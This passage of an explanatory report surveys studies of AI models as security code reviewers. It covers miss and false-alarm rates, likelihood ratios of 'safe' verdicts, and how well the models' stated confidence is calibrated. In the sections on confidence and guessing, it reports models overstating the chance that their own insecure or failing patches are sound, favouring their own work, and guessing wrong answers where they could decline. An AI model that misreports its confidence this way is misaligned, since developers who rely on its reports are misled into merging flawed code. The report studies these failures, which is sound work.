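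$$\frac{C+B}{B+R}$$

This ratio is above 1 only if the reviewer gets more pairs right than it reverses. A program that flags 70 percent of code at random would get 21 percent of pairs right and reverse another 21 percent, so its ratio would be exactly 1.

Many papers instead report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of vulnerable samples caught. If half the samples are vulnerable, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compared F1 with the pair outcomes for seven models on six benchmarks. F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but barely with how often it got pairs right (0.16). The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 but got only 1 percent of pairs right. If a vendor quotes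 only F1, customers may learn little more than how readily the product flags code.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Ding, Fu and colleagues built PrimeVul, the best-known set of pairs, because they distrusted the existing datasets (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024). Those datasets usually labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same commit. Manual checks of BigVul, a widely used dataset, had found that only 25 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. Some datasets also had the same functions in both the training and the test data. In one, these duplicates made up 18.9 percent of the test samples.

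PrimeVul uses stricter rules, labelling a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database points to it. In manual checks, 86 percent of the labels from the first rule and 92 percent from the second were correct. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions in C and C++, including several thousand pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version that share at least 80 percent of their text. StarCoder2, a small model trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 68 percent on BigVul's test data and 3 percent on PrimeVul's.

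GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, judged both versions correctly in 13 percent of the PrimeVul pairs. It called both versions vulnerable in 54 percent, called both safe in 24 percent, and mistook the vulnerable version for the fixed one in 8 percent. Ding and colleagues judged this no better than guessing, since random answers got 23 percent of pairs right. Their judgement seems slightly harsh, because random answers also reversed 25 percent. GPT-4 was 1.14 times as likely to call code safe when it was fixed as when it was vulnerable, so a "safe" verdict would have lowered a 10 percent chance of a flaw only to 8.9 percent.

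Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight models on 228 pieces of code, some written by hand and some from real projects. All the models often flagged repaired code as vulnerable. Changing the names of functions or variables, or adding library functions, caused GPT-4 to answer wrongly in 17 percent of cases and Google's PaLM2 in 26 percent.

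One of Ullah and colleagues' programs replaces special characters in a user's text with longer codes. It reserves room for each character to grow fourfold, but an ampersand becomes five characters, so a long string of ampersands overflows the space. Given the simplest prompt ten times, GPT-4 called both this program and the repaired version safe every time. A Google coding model, codechat-bison, gave the right verdict in nine runs out of ten, but its explanation in the response they print missed the ampersand problem.

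### Tests on flawed files only

Other studies test models only on code that contains a known flaw. They can measure how often a model misses a flaw but not how often it flags code that has none, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, with static analysis tools, which check source code without running it. The test set was 534 files from four large open-source projects, and a human reviewer had pointed out a security defect in each file. The median file was 815 lines long, much longer than the usual benchmark function. Because the models answered in prose, the researchers read each answer and judged whether it identified the reviewer's defect.

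The best model, DeepSeek-R1, identified the defect precisely in about 10 percent of reviews with its best prompt, and at least partly in 12 percent. On the Python files, its best precise score was 7 percent, against 0.4 percent for the best static tool. The static tools were at a disadvantage because they had to analyse files without the rest of the project, and because many of the defects depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, which such tools handle badly.

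DeepSeek-R1 gave no useful help in 31 percent of its reviews, typically because it reported that the file had no defects. One defect in the study let an attacker craft a disk image that would trick a server into copying its own main disk for them, and a model answered that it had detected no security defects. In the remaining 56 percent or so of its reviews, DeepSeek-R1 reported some other problem that Yu and colleagues could not confirm. If it reports such problems just as often in files without defects, a clean report from it is no evidence that a file is safe, even though fewer than a third of the defective files received one.

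*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested AI models twice on 56 vulnerabilities in code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. The researchers had run static analysers on 2,315 pieces of this code and confirmed the vulnerabilities by hand, in 48 files. In October 2024, GPT-4o found and repaired roughly half of them. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 found 46, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44, and they repaired between 42 and 44. Overall rates of detection and repair had risen to about 75–80 percent.

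These models missed about 20 percent of vulnerabilities and also raised false alarms, so the likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict must be below 5. For example, they reported several kinds of vulnerability in a file containing only a harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. The miss rate may be higher for code in general, because the experiment included only flaws that static analysers had already helped to find.

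### Newer models on paired code

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and a patched one. They asked about each version three times and took the majority verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 29 percent of the vulnerable versions and flagged 55 percent of the patched ones. GPT-5.2 missed 7 percent of the vulnerable versions but flagged 84 percent of the patched ones. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict was 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for GPT-5.2, both better than GPT-4's in 2024 but far below the 4.5 of the imaginary reviewer in the shop.

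Most models based their answers mainly on what the two versions had in common. Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in 80 percent of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. For 37 of all 68 models, they could not rule out that correct and reversed pairs were equally common. Models tuned specifically for security work did no better than the rest.

The models may be able to detect the difference despite their low scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify which version of a pair was vulnerable. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe was right 78 percent of the time. In their written verdicts, the six models they examined most closely ranked the versions correctly in only 50 to 57 percent of all pairs. However, the probe may have learned mainly to recognize added safety checks,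 because it did little better than chance on pairs where the fix removed code.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested DeepSeek's smaller "flash" model on 187 PrimeVul pairs, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, the model found 45 percent of the vulnerable functions and called 36 percent of all functions vulnerable, which implies a false-alarm rate of 27 percent. With reasoning, it found 78 percent of the vulnerable functions but called only 36 percent of the patched ones safe, a false-alarm rate of 64 percent. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict rose only from 1.3 to 1.6, so most of the apparent gain in detection came from the model calling more functions vulnerable, whether or not they were.

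### Code that looks dangerous but is safe

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built its Deception Benchmark to measure how often models raise false alarms about code that only looks risky. The benchmark contains 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, according to AWS's *The state of AI for security*. In one example, a web page puts a visitor's input into a database query, which looks like a SQL injection vulnerability. But the query treats the input only as data, so an attacker can't use it to inject commands.

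AWS generated each sample, tested it on leading models, and dropped it or made it harder if the models easily got it right. In most of the scored samples, a vulnerable and a safe version differ by a subtle fix. In the rest, the code stays the same and only its surroundings change, so that, for example, a network rule may block the connection an attack would need. Several reviewers independently checked every label, and AWS removed disputed samples from the scoring instead of relabelling them. A person then checked 100 random samples and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

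AWS had twelve models review the code under two prompts. When asked directly, the models missed 0 to 5 percent of the vulnerable samples but flagged 41 to 99 percent of the safe ones. With a "proof-of-exploit" prompt, which presumably makes the model show how an attack would work, false alarms fell by 17 to 74 percentage points, but misses rose to between 7 and 44 percent. No model kept both rates below 10 percent, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

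The published rates support more trust in "safe" verdicts. When asked directly, Claude Opus 5 judged 58.5 percent of the safe samples and 5.2 percent of the vulnerable ones to be safe, so its "safe" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 11. If those rates held for 1,000 of the shop's changes, 100 of them flawed, it would clear 527 sound changes and 5 flawed ones. A cleared change would then have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, low enough for the shop to merge it without calling the engineer.

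But the reviewer would also raise false alarms on 373 sound changes. A "safe" verdict from GPT-5.6 Sol had a ratio of about 8, but the model flagged 92.5 percent of the safe samples, so under the same assumptions it would clear only 68 of the 1,000 changes. A developer who gets a warning on nearly every change will probably stop reading the warnings.

Models in the AWS test had one attempt and no tools. AWS doubts that repeated attempts would help much with safe code, since nothing can confirm that a flaw is absent. However, Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several AI agents that first wrote down how the code should behave and then got 64 percent of PrimeVul pairs right. No single model without special training had got more than about 22 percent right on any such set.

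### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that control money on a blockchain, where a mistake can be hard to reverse. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) reports that earlier studies found many false alarms here too, and that asking the AI about one kind of flaw at a time reduced them.

*Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* (2026) follows that approach, with a separate prompt for each of 13 kinds of flaw. On average, its system caught 92 percent of vulnerable cases and cleared 85 percent of safe ones, so a "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 11. The detection rate ranged from 76 to 100 percent across the kinds of flaw, so the average may be much too optimistic for some. The researchers refined the prompts by hand, which they acknowledge limits how well the system handles unfamiliar flaws.

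Each "safe" verdict also covers only one of the 13 kinds of vulnerability, so ruling them all out takes 13 checks. If the errors were independent, a sound contract would pass every check only 12 percent of the time (0.85¹³).

### Likelihood ratios compared

The error rates in the table come from the studies or follow directly from their published counts. The last two columns are calculations that the studies do not report. The final column shows how far a "safe" verdict would lower a 10 percent chance of a flaw.

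| Test | Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance of a flaw after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, PrimeVul pairs | GPT-4, step by step | 33% | 63% | 1.1 | 8.9% |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk, C and C++ pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 49% | 45% | 1.1 | 8.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 73% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 55% | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.3 | 22% | 57% | 2.0 | 5.3% |
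| | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 84% | 2.3 | 4.6% |
| Liu and Gao, PrimeVul pairs | DeepSeek flash, no reasoning | 55% | 27% | 1.3 | 7.7% |
| | DeepSeek flash, reasoning | 22% | 64% | 1.6 | 6.4% |
| AWS, direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 92.5% | 8.3 | 1.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 95.7% | 22 | 0.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 5.2% | 41.5% | 11 | 1.0% |
| AWS, proof-of-exploit prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.1% | 58.6% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
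| | GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 10.1% | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 32.5% | 4.1 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 16.8% | 24.9% | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection*, smart contracts | One prompt per kind of flaw | 8% | 15% | 11 | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 appears three times, with ratios of 1.5, 4.1 and 22. AWS rounds its miss rates, so the last could be anything from 17 to 29. Since the model is the same, the spread comes from the test samples and the wording of the request, which a later section covers. Someone who knows only that Claude Opus 4.8 did a review can't tell which ratio applies, if any.

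With the two AWS prompts, the reviewer that was more accurate overall also gave weaker evidence when it called a sample safe. GPT-5.4 with the proof-of-exploit prompt classified 78 percent of samples correctly, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with the direct prompt. But a "safe" verdict from GPT-5.6 Sol was three times as strong as evidence of safety, because that model almost never called a vulnerable sample safe.

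AWS did not test the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which its post mentions. That model may well do better, given how much detection improved between 2024 and 2025, but the table is not a sound basis for estimating how much better.

### Whether the figures apply to ordinary code

Wrong labels make a good reviewer look worse than it is. If 8 percent of the samples labelled vulnerable are actually safe, a perfect reviewer will clear them and appear to miss 8 percent of flaws, so its measured likelihood ratio will be at most 12.5. With BigVul's labels, only a quarter of which were correct, a perfect reviewer would score about 1.3. PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate, so labelling errors can't explain a ratio as low as GPT-4's 1.1.

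Automatic security labels are also unreliable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared human labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o with those of two popular static analysers. Semgrep agreed with the human label on 65 percent of the programs and CodeQL on 61 percent. CodeQL labelled 80 percent of the programs secure, while the human checkers labelled 61 percent secure. The checkers looked only for the one kind of flaw that each task was meant to test, so their labels don't rule out other flaws.

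Memorised answers have the opposite effect. Companies train models on internet text that includes public fixes, so a model may recognise a flaw it could not have found itself. Cichoń and Dmitruk cannot rule this out for most of their pairs, which were public before any of the models they tested came out. Ullah and colleagues used vulnerabilities that became public after the training data of the models they tested ended, but newer models may have been trained on them. AWS wrote new samples and keeps the labels secret.

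Testing functions one at a time may be unfair to the reviewer. Ding and colleagues concede that it may amount to "asking an impossible question", since a function can be safe or unsafe depending on whether other code has already checked its input. For example, the shop might use a separate file, run before every page loads, to check who owns an order. A reviewer shown only the page would be right to worry, but the warning would count as a false alarm on the benchmark. Agents that can explore a whole project have this context. A November 2026 review, whose title also begins with *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), finds that such agents have discovered, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. These discoveries don't show how many flaws the agents missed.

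Benchmarks also contain a far higher proportion of flawed code than ordinary work does. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, collected equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, although harmless packages greatly outnumber malicious ones on npm. If the error rates stayed the same on ordinary code, the likelihood ratio would too, but precision, the share of warnings that are correct, would fall. Claude Opus 5's warnings under the direct prompt would be right about 70 percent of the time if half the samples were vulnerable, but about 7 percent of the time if 3 percent were, as in the full PrimeVul set.

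The error rates probably won't stay the same, however. The safe samples in a paired benchmark closely resemble vulnerable ones, and AWS deliberately chose safe code that fools models. Much of a shop's everyday code, such as a change to the colour of a button, gives a reviewer no reason for suspicion, so it should raise fewer false alarms there. That would make its "safe" verdicts look better on average, but most of the changes it cleared would be ones nobody was worried about. For a risky change like the order page, the rates on similar risky code are the better guide.

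The miss rate could go up or down. Liu and Gao's pairs contain faults such as reading past the end of a block of memory, where the reviewer can at least see a memory operation to examine. The order page has no suspicious operation, because its flaw is a missing line. A reviewer that has learned to react to dangerous-looking code could do very well on all these benchmarks and still judge the page safe.

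## Whether an AI's stated confidence can be believed

In the previous section's benchmarks, the reviewer had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A probability could be more useful. If the changes an AI reviewer rated 0.99 really were safer than those it rated 0.7, the shop could merge the 0.99s straight away and send the 0.7s to its engineer. But in two studies from 2026, the models' stated confidence was far above their actual success rates. One of the studies checked whether higher confidence went with better work, and found almost no connection.

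### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability. Researchers call the answer *verbalised confidence*. The model generates this number as it generates any other text, so it may not match how often the model is right. In a variant that Siddiq and colleagues call self-consistency prompting, the model first lists the vulnerabilities that the code it is assessing might have, then gives its number.

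Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into one score for the whole output. That score measures how predictable the text was to the model, which has little to do with security. Web pages very often look up an order by its number, so a model would probably write the code for that lookup with high token probabilities whether or not anything checked who owned the order.

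Repeated sampling runs the same task many times with some randomness. For a review, the confidence figure is the share of runs that end in "safe", which measures how stable the verdict is. A stable verdict can still be wrong, as when GPT-4 cleared Ullah and colleagues' flawed ampersand program in all ten runs. If the task is to write code and tests exist, the figure can instead be the share of outputs that pass, which measures how hard the task is for that model.

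All these figures concern whether a flaw exists. A severity rating is a separate claim, which experts can check once they know the flaw.

### Stated confidence in generated code

Siddiq and colleagues compared these methods on code that the models had written themselves. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 20 solutions to each of 100 Python tasks at each of six temperatures (settings for how randomly a model chooses tokens), for a total of 36,000 programs. Each task could easily lead to a particular kind of vulnerability and comes with functional tests and exploit tests.

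| Model | Secure programs | ECE, asked | ECE, asked, working programs only | ECE, token probabilities | False trust rate, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 0.29 | not available | 38% |

GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence that its code was secure averaged about 60 percent, although only about 14 percent of the code was secure. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Token probabilities were even less reliable, because nearly every insecure program scored 0.8 or higher.

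Figures from Siddiq and colleagues imply that at least about 70 percent of the outputs GPT-4o-mini rated above 0.8 were insecure. They report about 33 percent, but by their own definition that is the share of all outputs that were both rated above 0.8 and insecure. Only 14 percent of all outputs were secure, so even if every secure output was rated that highly, about 33 of every 47 highly rated outputs were insecure.

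The scoring exaggerates the overconfidence because it did not match the question. The researchers told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but they counted code that failed those tests as insecure. Only 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked. Giving a broken program a 0.9 chance of being secure might have been a sensible answer, yet it counted as an error.

Of the programs that worked, 39 percent were secure, which is a fairer comparison for the model's average security rating of 60 percent. When Siddiq and colleagues removed the broken programs, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so more than a third of the measured error came from code that didn't work. The rest looks like real overconfidence about security. The researchers recommend running functional tests before asking for a security rating, although this meant discarding 46 to 86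 percent of the programs, depending on the model.

Repeated sampling gave a calibration error near zero, but the method guarantees that result, because each solution's score is the share of the 20 sampled solutions that are secure. The scores can show that one task is riskier than another, but not which solution to a given task to use. Computing the scores also requires the exploit tests, and anyone who has those tests can run them on the program in question.

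Listing possible vulnerabilities first had mixed effects. At a temperature of 0, it raised GPT-4o-mini's calibration error to 0.55, but at a temperature of 1 the error was only about 0.07. The model's Brier score at a temperature of 1 was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by answering "12 percent" every time, the actual share of secure code at that temperature. The model had evidently become more pessimistic, but there is no sign that it had become better at telling secure programs from insecure ones.

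### From single programs to whole projects

Siddiq and colleagues then used 125 tasks based on published vulnerabilities in real C, Java, PHP and Python projects. The model received a description of the vulnerability and the relevant files, wrote a patch, and rated the chance that the patch was secure. The researchers built the project, ran its tests and tried a known exploit.

GPT-4o-mini's false trust rate rose from 16.9 percent on single programs to 83.2 percent on these patches. The other two models' rates rose from under 10 percent to at least 70 percent. Since 16.4 percent of GPT-4o-mini's patches were secure, almost all its insecure patches must have been rated 0.8 or higher, and a team that merged every patch with such a rating would have merged almost all the insecure ones.

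But the size of the rise is uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper gives GPT-4o-mini's false trust rate on single programs as 33.9 percent, twice the baseline used in this comparison. The paper also counted patches that did not build as insecure, and these account for 82 percent of the increase in GPT-4o-mini's calibration error. A developer would notice a failed build at once, so these patches are unlikely to reach a product. On patches that did build, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error was 0.50, slightly higher than its 0.46 on single programs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose much more, from 0.25 to 0.52.

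Low confidence was not much use as a trigger for automatic repair either. Siddiq and colleagues recalibrated the ratings for single programs and told the models to fix any program rated below 0.5. At most 2.4 percent of the flagged programs became secure. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next, the repairs broke about 70 percent of the programs that had worked before.

They conclude that confidence is best used to decide which outputs a person should examine first. That would work only if insecure programs tended to get lower confidence ratings than secure ones. None of their four measures tests this directly.

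### Confidence in finished patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches. A fresh agent running the same model then read each patch, explored the surrounding code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct, but could not run tests. Newer models now outperform all three.

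This study measures correctness, not security. A patch counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's tests, and a patch can pass them while leaking customers' addresses. It is unclear whether correctness or security is harder to judge. The models that Siddiq and colleagues tested were overconfident about both, but more so about whether their code worked, perhaps because the code shows a dangerous function call but not whether the test machine is missing a library.

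| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In an ordinary review, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as there were. Their estimates also barely separated working patches from failing ones. Even GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 may be luck, because there were so few tasks that the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.46 to 0.70, includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro gave most patches close to a 100 percent chance of working, but only about a fifth of those worked.

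Reading the finished patch may have made the models' estimates less useful. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate before any patch existed, the AUROC was slightly higher for every model, at 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. These differences could be due to chance.

One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent put the chance of success at 45 percent, because nobody could be sure of a setting's exact name without looking it up elsewhere. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent put it at 82 percent, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see plausible code pay less attention to how hard the task was.

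The researchers also asked for estimates of the chance of success while the work was in progress. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, and it fell slightly further in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Once the patch was finished, the average was 61 percent. The true success rate was 27 percent, so anyone relying on the estimates would have reached opposite conclusions depending on when they asked.

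### What recalibration can fix

A team that knows its reviewer is overconfident can use past cases to correct the ratings. Suppose two AI reviewers each rate 100 changes, 60 of which are safe. Each rates half of the changes 0.95 and the other half 0.8.

| | Safe among the 50 rated 0.95 | Safe among the 50 rated 0.8 | ECE | AUROC | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 30 | 30 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
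| Reviewer B | 45 | 15 | 0.275 | 0.81 | 0.9 and 0.3 |

The two reviewers start with the same average rating and the same calibration error. Recalibration replaces each rating with the share of changes given that rating that turned out to be safe, which brings both errors to zero. Reviewer B's ratings are now very informative, while Reviewer A's are all 0.6, a figure the team could have found by counting safe changes without consulting the reviewer.

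Real scores take many values, so teams usually fit a curve. Platt scaling, a common method, uses

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $s$ is the original score, $p'$ is the corrected probability, and $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the cases with known answers. If $a$ is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability. The ranking of the changes stays the same, and so does the AUROC. If the scores carry no information, the best $a$ is close to zero and every change gets roughly the average success rate.

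Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, report a case much like Reviewer A's. They recalibrated the token probabilities of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, on Python tasks that it solved 36 percent of the time. The calibration error fell to 0.002, which is almost perfect, but the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A buyer who saw only the calibration error might think the probabilities showed exactly which tasks the model had solved.

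Corrected ratings also depend on the proportion of safe changes in the sample used to calculate them. Reviewer B's corrected ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 are right only where 60 percent of changes are safe. In the shop's code, 90 percent are safe, so the colleague needs the likelihood ratio for each of Reviewer B's original ratings. Reviewer B gave 0.95 to 45 of the 60 safe changes and 5 of the 40 unsafe ones, so that rating has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.125, or 6. A 0.95 rating therefore lowers the chance of a flaw in the shop's code from 10 percent to 1.8 percent. The 0.8 rating sounds reassuring, but its ratio is 0.25/0.875, or 0.29, so it raises the chance of a flaw to 28 percent.

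So the colleague should interpret the stated number by checking how often the AI was right when it gave that number in the past. Even that record can mislead when the task changes. In the comparison with real projects, GPT-4o-mini overstated the security of its single programs by about 40 points and that of its project patches by about 70. A team that subtracted 40 points, based on the single programs, would still have been about 30 points too optimistic about the patches.

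### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In their ordinary prompt, Kaddour and colleagues asked the agent for the probability that the patch was correct. They also tried a prompt in which they first told the agent that its job was to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, and then asked for a probability. With the second prompt, average estimates fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, and the share of failing patches rated at least 0.7 fell from 72 to 45 percent.

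Their explanation is that an agent asked whether a patch is correct tends to collect evidence that it is. In one case, a patch added a single line meant to make a book's identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched how the catalogue handled other identifiers and put the chance that the patch was correct at 85 percent. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and put the chance at 25 percent. The patch failed. The extra searching raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

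For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search mainly lowered estimates across the board, by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones. The two groups therefore remained as hard to tell apart as before, despite what that example suggests. The lower estimates were closer to the truth only because most patches fail. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced calibration error much further, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the ordinary estimates differed so little between working and failing patches that the corrected figures were probably all close to 35 percent.

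The other two models may have become better at telling failing patches from working ones. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. Such an improvement would come from new information about particular patches, which a curve fitted to the ordinary scores could not provide. But with only 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically significant.

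### Agreement between models

Agreement among several confident models can be weak evidence that they are right. Before any patch existed, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, counting an estimate above 50 percent as a prediction of success. Only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. The models agreed mainly because they nearly always expected success.

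With the bug-search prompt, applied to finished patches, agreement fell to 44 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of the shared predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues think this disagreement reveals real uncertainty. The accuracy is still poor, since predicting failure every time would have been right for about 65 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches and 78 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. The models came from three different companies, but their errors overlapped, as in the earlier example of two reviewers.

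One possible cause of the overconfidence is that models favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74 percent for its own patches and 51 percent for Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91 percent against 72 percent for its own. Some of the preference for GPT's patches may be deserved, since they worked more often in the full set of tasks.

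Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main explanation. This experiment varied who wrote the patch. Self-attribution bias is a different effect, in which a model rates the same output more highly because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### How often current models guess

Evidence on newer models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. The test's net score therefore adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. A model with a chance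 $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$, if it answers, so guessing raises its expected score only if $p$ is above one half.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer.

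The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model better at recognising the gaps in its knowledge.

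Someone who has received an answer will want to know how often such answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly, so roughly 7 percent of its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong, so about 21 percent of its answers were wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but any given answer was more likely to be wrong.

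On the original version of the test, the guessing rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate was 15 percent on the original version and 4 percent on version 1.1, which left out questions that had become too easy. Rates from the two versions should therefore not be mixed. Argon guessed less than GPT-6 Astra on the original version, but it also answered fewer questions correctly, 50 percent against 63 percent.

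None of this measures security review directly, but a review can depend on facts of this kind. Suppose the order page calls a library function that may or may not check who is logged in. A model that doesn't know what the function does could say so, or it could assume the check is there and report no issues.

It would help the shop a great deal if the reviewer said when it couldn't tell whether a change was sound. The reviewer in the earlier example cleared 810 sound changes and 20 flawed ones, so a cleared change had a 2.4 percent chance of a flaw. Suppose it had answered "can't tell" for 160 of those sound changes and 15 of the flawed ones. Of the 655 changes it still cleared, 5 would have a flaw. That is 0.8 percent, below the 1.3 percent at which the engineer's review becomes worthwhile, so the shop could merge those changes and send the engineer the 175 unclear ones. But if the reviewer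 said "can't tell" at random, the risk among the changes it still cleared would stay at 2.4 percent.

### Training and internal signals

Companies could also train models to state more accurate probabilities. If a model earns a reward only for being right, its stated confidence makes no difference to the reward, and training does nothing to correct it. Suppose training also subtracts a penalty equal to the Brier score. If the model is right with probability $p$ and states a confidence of $c$, the expected penalty is

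$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $c=p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Kaddour and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damani and colleagues that adds a reward for calibration to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

Such a reward doesn't guarantee that a model can tell safe code from unsafe code. A model that can't would minimise the penalty by stating the average rate every time, as Reviewer A's corrected ratings do. Training also needs many cases with known answers, which Kaddour and colleagues name as the main obstacle to training models to judge their own work. The obstacle is worse for security, because code labelled "safe" may contain a flaw nobody has found, and training would then reward the model for being confident that the code was safe.

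Another approach reads the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it states. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe did this for vulnerable and patched functions. Mammen and colleagues applied this to agents, using three small open models on about 2,200 tasks that involved shell commands, databases or Python. They recorded the model's internal state at each action, averaged these states over the run, and compressed the average to 64 numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the run had succeeded.

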